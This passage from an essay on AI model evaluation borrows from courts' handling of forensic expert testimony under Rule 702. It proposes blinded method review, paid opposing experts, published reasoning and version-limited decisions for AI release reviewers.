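The courts' experience suggests that applying the same written criteria to reassuring and alarming results, though the easiest remedy, is not enough. Rule 702 already has the same wording for every party, and Garrett and Fabricant blame judges' inaction more than that wording. Concern about forensic testimony helped prompt the work that led to the 2023 amendment, according to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*. But the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group that favours strict screening, complains that trial courts have responded inconsistently.

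Criteria would work better if reviewers had to grade the method before learning the result. Someone outside the review could remove the conclusion and the names from each report before the reviewer records whether the test cases, labels and error rates were good enough. This would be hard for a well-known model, but even partial blinding would make it harder for reviewers to lower the standard later for a result they like.

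Paying for an opposing expert would address the first two premises more directly. The reviewer would choose the expert, the developer would pay a fee fixed in advance, and the expert would examine alarming claims as well as reassuring ones. The main risk is that someone hired to find faults will find them in any study. Civil defendants may win so many challenges partly because they can afford to look for every flaw. The expert should therefore have to say how much each fault changes the conclusion. For example, the error in Apollo's threshold changed the result a great deal, while a missing software package usually would not.

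If AI reviewers published their reasons, outsiders could check whether they treat the two kinds of result alike. Risinger could count rulings only because judges had written them down, and the collection still missed a spoken ruling limiting handwriting experts in the Oklahoma City bombing case, because no law reporter had published it. AI reviewers should publish their reasons whether they accept or reject evidence, and withhold only details that would create a security risk.

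*Marsh* shows a danger in this remedy, because later reviewers can copy a published decision without checking it. Each decision should name the model version and the use it covers, and lapse when the developer changes either. A later reviewer could still borrow the reasoning, but would need new measurements.

All these remedies need someone with the power to impose them, and AI reviewers do not have a court's powers by default. A federal judge can order a party to hand over documents, exclude evidence if it refuses, and rule against it without fear of dismissal. A release committee works for the developer. An outside evaluator may depend on the developer for access and sometimes for payment, and a regulator has only the powers its legislature has granted. Criminal defendants have a right to a lawyer, even if that lawyer is overworked, but the people a model might harm usually have no representative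 when a developer decides to release it. An evaluator that cannot change these conditions could still make its terms public before it starts, including what it may see, what it may publish and who is paying.
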